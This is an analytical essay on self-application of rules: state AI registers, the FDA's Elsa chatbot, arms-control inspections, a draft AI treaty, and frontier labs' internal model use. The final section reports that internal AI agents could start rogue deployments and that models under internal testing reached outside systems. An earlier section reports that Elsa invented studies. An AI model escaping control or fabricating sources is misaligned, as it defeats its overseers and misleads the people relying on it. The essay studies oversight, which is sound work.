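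The first inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), found no high-risk systems. This was hard to believe. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the state's corrections department had been scoring prisoners with a program called COMPAS for at least a decade. The employment department had used a fraud detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people between Christmas and New Year in 2020.

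The second inventory came out in June 2026. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six systems in use, one in development and one that a university campus had tried and dropped. Three of the six in use are in corrections. Two affect students at California State University: a remote exam system and a detector of AI-written work. The sixth screens unemployment claims for fraud.

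The California Static Risk Assessment, one of the corrections systems, shows why the category matters. It uses age, gender and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release on parole, and produces a score from 1 to 5. A prisoner who scores 5 can't join certain community reentry programmes and faces closer supervision on parole. The corrections department can't change an automated score, so anyone who wants to appeal has to go to the county that reported the criminal history.

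The second inventory is a large improvement, but the technology department's method was better at removing systems than at finding them. The department surveyed 182 agencies, received 175 replies and excused the other seven. It then interviewed the agencies that had reported a high-risk system to check that the system belonged on the list. Six agencies withdrew seven systems, apparently for good reason in some cases, such as that of a cybersecurity tool. The department does not describe interviewing agencies that had answered "no", although it let agencies add a system after the first deadline.

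In the CalMatters guest commentary *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026), Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, who research technology and privacy at two universities, name two systems that are still missing. One is an assessment tool that they link to cuts in home care for disabled people. The other is a model that predicts health risks among people on Medi-Cal, the state's public health insurance. Agencies might argue that neither fits the legal definition, but the home care tool's assessments, at least, seem close to decisions about access to health care.

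Copeland and Glaberson had also requested the data behind the first inventory. They received one spreadsheet with "no" beside each agency. They object that nobody verifies the answers and that agencies face no consequences for wrong ones. California is stricter with AI developers, which must report safety incidents by a legal deadline.

They also argue that inventories are the wrong remedy, because a state that builds a bureaucracy to record these systems has already accepted them. This is an objection to the rule itself, and it would apply even if every agency had filled in the survey correctly.

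KPBS noticed other omissions, including Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees, and a university contract for ChatGPT. These are weaker evidence of a failure to comply, because an assistant that drafts documents doesn't necessarily help make decisions about members of the public. In May 2026, legislators let a bill die that would have stopped state employees from basing a decision solely on an automated system.

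### The UK's register

The UK asks for more detail about each tool. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public body publishes a record of how and why it uses an algorithmic tool. According to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the standard is mandatory for all government departments, and for public bodies attached to them that deliver services or deal directly with the public. Clark (2025), then a minister, told Parliament in *Public Sector* that it applies to tools that significantly influence public decisions or interact with the public. There are exemptions, including one for national security.

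PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025) reported that departments would also have to comply with the standard under the guidance that controls their technology spending. California's inventory is not tied to a comparable spending control.

The register has grown quickly. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in 2025 and 125 in March 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026). *Document type*, a technical page about the government's website, gives a newer count of 155. Ministers have struggled to keep track of the number. Clark put it at more than 70 in July 2025, but in November her colleague Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, told Parliament that it was "over 36".

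Whether the register is complete depends on what it is expected to contain. The government promised to publish, by the end of 2025, records for all the relevant tools it had identified in its departments by March of that year. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on an OECD website, reports that it did so. Yet the science and technology department, which is responsible for the standard, told the committee that it knew some expected records were missing. Both statements can be true, because the promise did not cover public bodies attached to departments or tools identified later. Without a count of all the tools in use, nobody can say what share the 155 records represent.

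Fraud detection is probably a gap in the records. Only 11 mentioned fraud in February 2026, and the committee concluded that departments were not being open enough about this use. Its chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, made the same point about an anti-fraud algorithm that the welfare department had launched five years earlier. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that he took the case as a lesson in why departments have to be open about machine learning if they want the public to trust it. The committee accepted that a detailed record might help fraudsters, and asked for as much transparency as possible without assisting them.

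### The drug regulator's chatbot

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed standards for AI that companies use in their evidence about drugs. Its guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), was still a draft in mid-2026. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, summarises the guidance's seven-step process. A company has to establish that a model's output is credible for one specific use, rather than in general, and the assessment depends on how risky that use is.

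Five months later the FDA launched Elsa, a chatbot its staff could use to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels, review plans for clinical trials and choose sites to inspect. About 6,000 employees were using it each week by late June 2025, according to RAPS's *FDA* (2025), a report from a professional society for regulatory staff.

At a conference that month, the FDA's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, said that Elsa "can't hallucinate", meaning that it could not make things up. He later said this was true only when Elsa was working from a library of documents and had to cite them, and that otherwise it could hallucinate like any other language model. Even the narrower claim is doubtful, because a chatbot can cite a real document and still misdescribe it. Walsh also relied on training, on-screen warnings and the several people who review any document before the FDA releases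 it.

In July, CNN reported that three employees had seen Elsa invent studies or misrepresent real ones. One of them considered it unreliable for anything staff had no time to double-check. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025) collected the official replies. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said he had not heard these concerns and stressed that using Elsa was voluntary. A spokesperson for the health department, the FDA's parent, said CNN had taken information out of context and relied on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version. However, Walsh acknowledged in The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* that Elsa was no different from many other language models.

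The employees' accounts are credible, partly because Walsh had already conceded that this kind of error was possible. They don't show how often such errors happened, and Engadget doesn't describe any drug decision based on an invented study.

Elsa would probably have difficulty meeting the FDA's draft standard for companies, at least judging by Walsh's public evidence. He described design features and human checks but gave no test results for particular uses. The comparison is inexact because the draft concerns AI output that a company submits as evidence about a drug, while Elsa mostly helps staff read and write. But staff could use Elsa both to draft emails and to review clinical trial plans, and reviewing a trial plan is much closer to a decision about a drug.

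The White House memo applies more directly to the FDA. Elsa would count as high-impact if its output became a principal basis for health and safety decisions, whether or not a human reviewed that output. The health department was among the agencies that had not posted an updated inventory when FedScoop asked, so outsiders had no current account of how it classified the chatbot.

In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0, which can search data from more than 40 previously separate systems. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, warns that an error can now spread through a whole review, and that staff who rely on Elsa may lose the skill to notice one. Human checking also depends on having enough staff, and the health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025, though it later rehired some.

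The new version of Elsa can also search the web, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*. A year earlier, Walsh had called exposure to the internet a big security risk and doubted that Elsa would ever have real-time access. The FDA describes the new feature as secure, so the agency may have addressed his worry that confidential documents could leak.

Federal health agencies have also published reports that cited fake studies. VICE's *The FDA’s AI Is Busy Approving Drugs and Hallucinating Fake Studies* mentions at least a couple of cases, although at first VICE could only speculate about the cause. Whether or not AI produced the fake references, they are a reason to doubt Walsh's assurance that enough people would read a document to catch its mistakes.

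## Do states accept the inspections they demand of other states?

Governments also make rules for one another, and in arms control the inspectors may work for a rival. For much of the 1980s, the United States demanded more intrusive inspections than the Soviet Union would allow. When the Soviets agreed to such inspections, American agencies asked to keep many of their own sites closed to inspectors.

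### Chemical weapons: from "anywhere, any time" to managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. In routine inspections, an international team checks the sites that a member has declared. A member can also request a challenge inspection, in which a team visits a suspect site in another member's territory, whether or not that site was declared.

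The idea came from a draft treaty that George Bush, then US vice president, presented in Geneva on April 18, 1984. Smithson, in *Still Rudderless*, a 1999 review of the convention's first two years, says it proposed inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal. She calls the proposal revolutionary because states then monitored arms control with satellites and spies, and the superpowers had not yet exchanged even routine inspections.

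The draft was less even-handed than the slogan suggested. According to the U.S. Army's *Chem Inspection*, the draft gave inspectors access to any location that a state's government controlled. The Soviet government owned nearly all of its country's industry, while most American chemical plants were private. Under that wording, inspectors could have demanded entry to a Soviet fertiliser factory but not to a privately owned American one.

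The Soviet Union dismissed the draft immediately, according to a chronology published by the Federation of American Scientists. Moscow had already declined an invitation to a 1983 workshop at an American site for destroying chemical weapons, apparently because it did not want to extend a similar invitation in return, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Move Toward Pact to Ban Chemical Arms*. In 1986, Moscow's refusal to allow short-notice inspections of suspected sites was still a key obstacle, according to the same newspaper's *Soviets Stall on Chemical Arms, U.S. Aides Say*.

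On August 6, 1987, the Soviet foreign minister told the Geneva conference that his country accepted challenge inspections without a right of refusal. Two months later, Soviet officials showed foreign delegates the munitions at their Shikhany chemical weapons site.

Washington first retreated that same August, in separate talks on eliminating medium- and shorter-range missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* reported that President Reagan had approved a proposal to withdraw the American demand for continuous inspection of Soviet missile plants and sharply limit short-notice visits to suspected sites. The CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy opposed such visits wherever inspectors might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapon technology. Britain and West Germany also objected to Soviet inspections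 near their sensitive bases. Officials also gave the more technical reason that the Soviets had agreed in July to give up these missiles worldwide, which would make a hidden force harder to maintain.

The United States took longer to retreat from its demands for chemical weapons inspections. In July 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan jointly proposed a new version of challenge inspections. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed the treaty, describes Washington's decision to drop "any time, anywhere" inspections as a concession that sped up the talks. Fear of exposing secret sites probably contributed to the decision, since the same agencies had the same secrets to protect as in the missile talks, but the direct evidence of that motive comes from the missile talks.

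The compromise in the final convention is called managed access. A member still may not refuse a challenge inspection, but it can limit what the inspectors see. It may cover equipment, log off computers, remove sensitive papers, or ask the team to pick a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, an air force could cover a secret aircraft and let the team test the hangar for traces of nerve agent.

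The state that proposed the 1984 inspection rule would not accept it. Managed access weakened the rule for every state instead of exempting the proposer. It lets states cover sensitive equipment with a sheet, and a cheating state can use that sheet to hide evidence, so inspectors will miss some things they would have found under the original rule.

Nobody knows how well the compromise works, because challenge inspections had never taken place when Smithson wrote, and *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) still treated them as unexplored. The article takes up a question from Paul Walker, an arms control specialist, who asked why the United States did not request an inspection if it knew enough about Syria's chemical weapons facilities to fire missiles at them in 2018.

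### The exemptions in the American law

Congress passed the law that implements the convention in October 1998. Smithson identifies three exemptions in it:

- The president may refuse a challenge inspection that "may pose a threat" to national security interests.
- Inspectors may not take samples out of the United States for analysis.
- Companies need not declare certain mixtures unless the chemical of concern makes up at least 80% of them. American officials and industry representatives had informally agreed on 30% with other governments.

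The first exemption restores the right to refuse inspections, which the United States had set out to abolish. Some officials in the Clinton administration said the exemption was standard wording and that no president would use it. Smithson replies that the convention already penalises frivolous requests, and that even an unused exemption encourages other states to copy it. She also does not think the chemical industry was responsible for the exemptions, since it had supported the treaty and had not asked for them.

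American officials also resisted routine inspections. In one early visit, the inspectors had brought the wrong electrical adapter, and their hosts would not lend them the right one or let them buy it at a nearby shop. More seriously, officials refused to let inspectors weigh large containers of chemical agent. They cited safety, but privately conceded that some of the agent had evaporated and that weighing would have shown the American declaration was inaccurate. Under the missile treaty, the United States had insisted on measuring Soviet missile stages because it did not trust the markings on the outside.

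The United States also failed to comply in a simpler way. Two years after the convention took effect, it had still not declared the relevant sites in its chemical industry.

The exemption Congress wrote for the United States began to weaken the rule for every country. Russia and South Korea repeated the American arguments against tagging and sampling munitions almost word for word, and India objected to the use of weighing equipment. Two countries told the head of the inspectorate that they would copy the ban on sending samples abroad. Several others, including France and China, threatened to stop inspections at home until the United States submitted its industry declaration.

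Smithson strongly supported the convention and relied partly on anonymous interviews, so her account may be harsher than an American official's would be. She reports that behaviour improved on some later visits, and that the United States opened its chemical weapons sites and seemed to have nothing to hide. Resistance to inspection is poor evidence of cheating, because even a state that was already destroying its arsenal found foreign inspectors hard to tolerate.

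### Proposing a rule in the expectation of refusal

A state can benefit from proposing an intrusive rule that it expects a rival to reject. The state looks serious about verification, the rival looks guilty for refusing, and neither state is inspected. A Soviet text in the Marxists Internet Archive makes roughly this accusation, calling the 1984 draft a ploy to rule out progress in the talks.

The Soviets had an obvious interest in saying so, and some evidence points the other way. An earlier confidential Department of Defense position paper listed mandatory inspection of suspected violations as essential to any chemical weapons agreement. Officials had little reason to pretend in an internal document. They may have sincerely wanted the rule but thought much harder about Soviet sites than about American ones.

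The United States risked very little by demanding inspections while the Soviet Union refused them. Once the Soviets agreed, the CIA and other agencies had to think about which buildings Soviet inspectors might enter, and their objections became urgent. The proposal alone was therefore weak evidence of what the United States would accept.

Moscow also committed itself to little by agreeing in principle. The Soviet Union was secretly running a biological weapons programme in violation of another treaty, as Russia's president admitted in 1992, so its foreign minister's speech was weak evidence that it would open every site. The missile inspections that the two countries began exchanging in mid-1988 were much better evidence, because each country then had foreign inspectors on its soil.

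### Nuclear safeguards

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is openly unequal. Five states may keep their nuclear weapons, while every other member promises not to acquire any and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that its nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

During the negotiations, countries with growing nuclear industries, such as West Germany and Japan, objected that inspections would burden only them. Inspectors might interrupt work at their plants or pass on commercial secrets, while their American competitors would face neither risk.

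President Lyndon Johnson said on December 2, 1967, that the United States was not asking other countries to accept safeguards that it would refuse itself. He offered to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect all American nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance". Under the resulting agreement, in force since 1980, the United States lists eligible facilities and the agency chooses which to inspect. The United States can also remove a facility from the list.

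The national security exclusion exempts warheads, the plants that make them and the fuel for naval reactors from inspection. These are what most concern a country worried about American nuclear weapons, and the United States decides for itself what the exclusion covers. Because the United States openly has thousands of nuclear weapons, inspecting its power stations can't show that it has none.

Johnson's offer makes more sense as a way to place an equivalent burden on American companies. It answered the commercial complaint, because an American power company could now face the same inspectors as a German one, but it did not change the inequality in weapons on which the treaty was based.

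### What an AI treaty would open to inspectors

No state has proposed a detailed inspection treaty for AI on the scale of these agreements, but researchers have drafted one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers such AI likely to cause human extinction. If the United States adopted their text as its own proposal, it would have to accept the following inspections at home:

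| Object of inspection | What the United States would have to allow |
|---|---|
| Training runs | A ban above 10^24 operations. Above 10^22, disclosure of the code and data in advance, and written approval from a Chinese inspector at the site |
| AI chips | Declaration of every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), an updated register every 90 days, and notice before any chips move |
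| Chip factories | Monitoring of new AI chips from fabrication to installation |
| Data centres | Continuous checks on how the chips are used, possibly with resident inspectors, cameras and a remote off switch |
| Researchers | Possible interviews by Chinese officials, and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations |
| Suspected secret sites | Access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, if the coalition's Executive Council agrees |

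The ban on training starts at one-hundredth of the computing power that defines a frontier model under California and New York law, so it would stop every American frontier developer from training new models at its usual scale. China would have to accept the same limits and inspections. The draft therefore passes the coverage test for both leading powers.

The arrangement is less equal for states other than the United States and China, which would be the only initial members of the Executive Council. Their inspectors would have to approve larger training runs in France or India, whose governments would have no matching right over American runs. Both powers would also receive all the information that the coalition's technical body collects. Scher and colleagues defend this on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI, and they leave room for other states to join the council. Non-nuclear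 states may find this familiar, but here the two privileged states would give up the same dangerous activity as the others.

Scher and colleagues address reciprocity most directly when they discuss sensitive data centres. Militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, so the draft allows more automated checks at such sites and less physical access for foreign inspectors, which is close to managed access. Scher and colleagues warn that different treatment could hurt the agreement if other parties see it as unfair. The concern is reasonable, because military data centres are the sites a state would most want to protect and are also good places to hide a forbidden training run.

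The draft also bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training site. Congress imposed a similar restriction on chemical samples, but only for the United States. The draft's restriction would bind every party from the start, which would give states less reason to resent it.

Challenge inspections are the weakest part of the draft under the symmetry test. Scher and colleagues modelled them on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes within 12 hours to stop it, whereas the AI draft requires the consensus of the Executive Council before an inspection can proceed. If China suspected a secret data centre in Nevada, the United States could block the inspection by voting no, and China could likewise block an inspection on its own territory.

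If one side vetoed an inspection, the other could still rely on its own intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, whom the draft protects and offers asylum. The draft also permits sabotage or military strikes as a last resort when there is credible evidence of a violation. But a state that blocked an inspection to protect an innocent secret could look guilty, and its rival would have fewer peaceful ways to find out whether it was. An inspection that neither side could veto would be harder to accept but probably safer.

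A state can show that it is serious about its proposal by accepting some of the burden first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, and then negotiate a deal. He names the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues as one option. A pause would be a large enough sacrifice to provide some evidence of seriousness, but it would not show whether the United States would admit a Chinese inspector to a military data centre.

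### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have so far agreed to much less. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

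In a speech on November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a planned channel between the US and China. It would let either government quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its AI models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Bessent also expected the two countries to compare how they review advanced models before deployment.

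The arrangement is reciprocal but requires little of either side. Neither of the quoted statements defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or gives anyone a right to inspect. An American developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California, but the US government could apparently wait as long as it liked before telling China. Each government would also have to rely on the other's honesty, since a lack of reports could mean either that no incident had occurred or that the other government had not disclosed one.

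## Do AI companies' safety rules cover their own use of their models?

Outsiders mostly have to rely on what an AI company tells them about its in-house use of a model, much as they do when a government reports its own AI incidents. California and New York law explicitly cover internal deployment, the EU AI Act probably covers most of it, and the leading developers' safety frameworks also address it. But the laws and the frameworks let the company decide when many of its duties begin, and outsiders can seldom check that decision.

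### How internal use differs from release

A developer often gives its own staff a less restricted model than the one it sells. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, including dangerous ones that public models refuse. Some safety work, such as measuring how much a model could help someone who wanted to misuse it, depends on these versions.

An internal model may also have much wider access than a customer's chatbot, which can't run code on the developer's servers. An internal agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks largely by itself, may be able to read the company's private code, change its experimental code and start training runs. Staff with the right permissions can rewrite the agent's instructions or connect it to other agents.

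Faults in an internal model are also easier to miss, because only the company sees how it behaves. Customers, journalists and competitors study a released model and complain in public when it misbehaves.

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on April 7, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Anthropic later judged the model too dangerous to sell widely because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. It gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general release.

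Anthropic did set aside 24 hours to test the model's behaviour under stress before wide internal use, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026). Six weeks of internal use before release is also short compared with GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for about six months before releasing it.

Internal use has grown quickly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, collects the companies' own figures. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Claude now writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. It also "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad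 request while people supervise. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

A safety rule that begins at release would therefore miss much of what these models do. It would also miss the stage at which one model can affect the next, because agents now help prepare training data and analyse safety tests. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misalignment, when a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, is more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through external use. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that models under internal testing had reached outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates one of its four cases to January, about seven months before the company found it.

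### Three gaps in the law

Kwon and Casper studied the main frontier AI laws as they stood in January 2026 and found three gaps: unclear scope, checks that happen at fixed moments, and information that only the company holds.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model. Other duties do cover internal use. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" in-house, and disclose any connection with internal use in its incident reports.

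Neither statute defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results. A developer could let 200 engineers work with a new model for a month and claim that it was still testing the model. The RAISE Act is also limited to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

The EU's code of practice lets companies define their own risk levels and decide which risks are acceptable. A developer could classify its own offices as low-risk and apply weaker safeguards there.

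Assessments at fixed times can miss gradual changes to an internal model. A released product tends to have versions, and a regulator can ask for an assessment of each, but an internal model may change every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then spends February training it further and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be far more capable, although no single change seemed large enough to report.

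In California and New York, developers write their own criteria for when a modified model needs new disclosures. Their summaries of internal-use risk are due every three months, but Delaney and colleagues point out that the statutes also permit "another reasonable schedule". The EU code deals with continuous change more directly. Companies that sign it must update their report on a model when its capabilities change materially, though they still judge what is material. The code's example of such a change is a model getting access to more tools.

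**Information that only the company holds.** California and New York regulators receive summaries of test results, not the results themselves, and neither law provides an independent way to verify the summaries. New York requires large developers to register and to renew every two years, so it knows which companies to ask. California has no register, but it does have whistleblower protections, and Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in New York's RAISE Act. The EU code requires a company to submit a detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, the regulator mainly receives a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

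A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give the government stronger powers and still have this problem. Officials could demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know that the developer had a model worth examining. The bill would also ban deploying models that break its rules, but that ban applies only to external release.

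SB 53 and the RAISE Act therefore pass the coverage test for internal use, but outsiders can hardly apply the compliance test. The duties are also weak because, as Delaney and colleagues note, neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan a company must follow.

Kwon and Casper discuss two ways to make the scope clearer. Duties could begin when a model does work that the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. These conditions target the risk well, but regulators would depend on the company to report them. Alternatively, duties could begin once internal use of a model passes a fixed amount of computing power. That would be easier to verify, though it might cover a harmless model that runs all day and miss a dangerous one used sparingly.

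### Does the EU AI Act cover internal use?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act explicitly mention internal use, but the AI Act doesn't clearly state whether it covers it. Pistillo (2026) examines the arguments on both sides in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* and concludes that the Act arguably covers most internal use, but calls the question open.

The case for coverage is simplest for AI systems, meaning a model together with the software and tools that let it act. The Act applies to a provider that puts a system "into service" in the EU, which includes supplying it "for own use". An American developer that gives an in-house coding agent to its staff in Dublin therefore seems covered. If the agent runs only in California but the Dublin staff use its results, the developer may still be covered, because the Act also applies to foreign systems whose output is used in the EU.

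Most of the duties that matter for frontier developers attach to general-purpose models, however, and here the argument is harder. The Act applies to a model when the provider places it "on the market", which sounds like selling it. Pistillo offers two ways round this:

- Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An in-house research agent fits this description, because a model needs tools and permissions before it can do much research.
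- "Placing on the market" might be broad enough to include use within the provider's own business. The European Commission's guidelines list a model "used for internal processes" as an example.

Pistillo finds the recital more persuasive because the broad reading would leave little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service. He adds that if general-purpose models were excluded, the Act would, oddly, apply to a company's narrower in-house tools but not to its most capable models.

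Article 2(8) is one of two exemptions that a company could cite to avoid the Act. It excludes research, testing and development before a model or system is put into service or placed on the market. Pistillo argues that this exemption ends when the model is first deployed, even if only internally, so it would cover training a model but not using the finished model within the company.

Article 2(6) excludes AI developed and used solely for "scientific research and development". A company might argue that this exclusion covers its research agents. Pistillo answers that the preamble separates scientific from product-oriented research, and he uses the EU's chemicals regulation to explain the difference. That regulation defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and it treats scaling up production as product-oriented. By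 analogy, training a small model to show how deception arises would be scientific research, while using an agent to improve the next commercial model would be product-oriented.

The analogy helps with clear cases but is a weak basis for a general rule. Pistillo concedes that some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and that the General Data Protection Regulation describes scientific research without mentioning scale. The purpose of research can be just as hard to determine, because a general discovery about how models learn may end up in next year's product.

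Pistillo quotes a possibly more serious obstacle only in a footnote. Recital 97 also exempts a provider from the duties on models when it uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Anthropic could hardly call its internal use of Claude inessential, since Claude writes most of the company's code. A developer with a smaller research deployment would have a better chance of qualifying for the exemption.

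The best argument that the law covers internal models and a strong argument that it doesn't both come from the same recital. Recitals can help to interpret a law's articles but can't override them. The law probably still covers an agent that helps to build commercial models. Kwon and Casper reach a similar view, but they rely on an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, so their agreement adds little independent support.

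### What the companies' own frameworks promise

AI developers use their safety frameworks to propose how a frontier company should behave, so how they use their own models internally is a direct test of whether they apply their rules to themselves.

In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind what safety testing they required before broad internal deployment of a frontier model. One company reported no formal requirements, while another required the same effort as for external release. OpenAI said that models that reached "Critical", the highest risk level in its framework, or were forecast to reach it, would need extra safeguards during development whether or not it released them. OpenAI had no such models at the time.

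The companies also differed on the timing of outside safety tests. One had completed them before broad internal deployment, one had completed only some of them, and one had waited until afterwards. Two restricted helpful-only models to staff with a legitimate research need, for a limited time. One kept a log of all inputs and outputs of its internal models for at least 30 days. None reported monitoring internal outputs live and automatically altering suspicious ones. These are the companies' own accounts and predate the huge growth in agent use during 2026, so they are a better guide to how much practice varied than to what each company does now.

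The written frameworks are more alike. The table compares clauses quoted by Pistillo, by Delaney and colleagues, and in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The frameworks change often, and Anthropic has since revised its research threshold.

| Subject of the clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to do AI research | Can the model fully automate an entry-level remote researcher, or dramatically speed up progress? | Can the model accelerate AI research, including by improving itself? | Can the model substantially speed up AI progress, or automate any Google team that works on AI capabilities? |
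| Danger inside the company | A threshold for models with "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" | Safeguards must withstand malicious insiders and misaligned models | Example safeguards for high-stakes internal deployments where a model might undermine human control |
| Outside evaluation | "as appropriate" | "when available and feasible" | "as appropriate" |

All three frameworks address dangers inside the company, but their promises are looser than they first appear. Google DeepMind refers to internal deployments most directly, but it offers its safeguards as examples. In its survey answer, OpenAI ties the extra safeguards to a level that none of its models had reached. All three companies keep some discretion over when outsiders should test a model.

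Anthropic publishes an unusual amount about its internal use of its models. Its August *Risk Report* covers unreleased models, describes a review before internal deployment and includes an appendix on how the company monitors its own agents. On the report's cut-off date, July 15, Anthropic's most capable model overall was an internal one called only "Model 2". A report tied to product launches would have left that model out. However, Anthropic has been considering whether to reserve certain decisions for people as agents take over more of its research, and Pistillo and colleagues note that it has not yet said which decisions.

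Anthropic also has a "frontier compliance framework" that supplements its main safety policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an October commentary, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised the framework as a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz also reports that Amodei defended both the framework and recent changes to the main policy as necessary for flexibility.

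It is reasonable to want flexibility, because internal use changes from month to month and a detailed promise about how staff may use agents could soon forbid something harmless or overlook something dangerous. But if Calvin is right about the document, Anthropic could change any of its internal practices without violating it, so the compliance test would have nothing to check. The company could keep most of the flexibility by committing to a procedure instead, such as a written review before each major internal deployment, and leaving the content of the review open.

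### What outsiders found inside the companies

In May 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, the first assessment of internal deployment across several companies. The report covered February and March. Four developers took part (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google), and each let METR use the strongest models it had in-house, according to Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues.

Pistillo cites its finding that the companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. That lead is shorter than the usual reporting period in California and New York. A company could start using a model internally just after sending the state a summary and release it before the next summary was due. The regulator might then not read about the internal use until after the release.

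Pistillo and colleagues quote METR's judgement that internal agents also plausibly had "the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without the company's permission or control.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports examine one company more closely:

- **May 2026.** Anthropic's February report had argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) published an original review and an updated one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, and the updated version still contains this criticism.
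- **October 2026.** Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is weak evidence about what happens inside the company.
- **November 2026.** METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

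The November finding matters most for self-application. A threshold in a safety framework works only if the company recognises when a model has reached it, and METR, a well-informed outsider, thought Anthropic might have failed to do so. METR did not conclude that the models were dangerous. The risk was low either way, but the same kind of mistake could matter much more with a stronger model.

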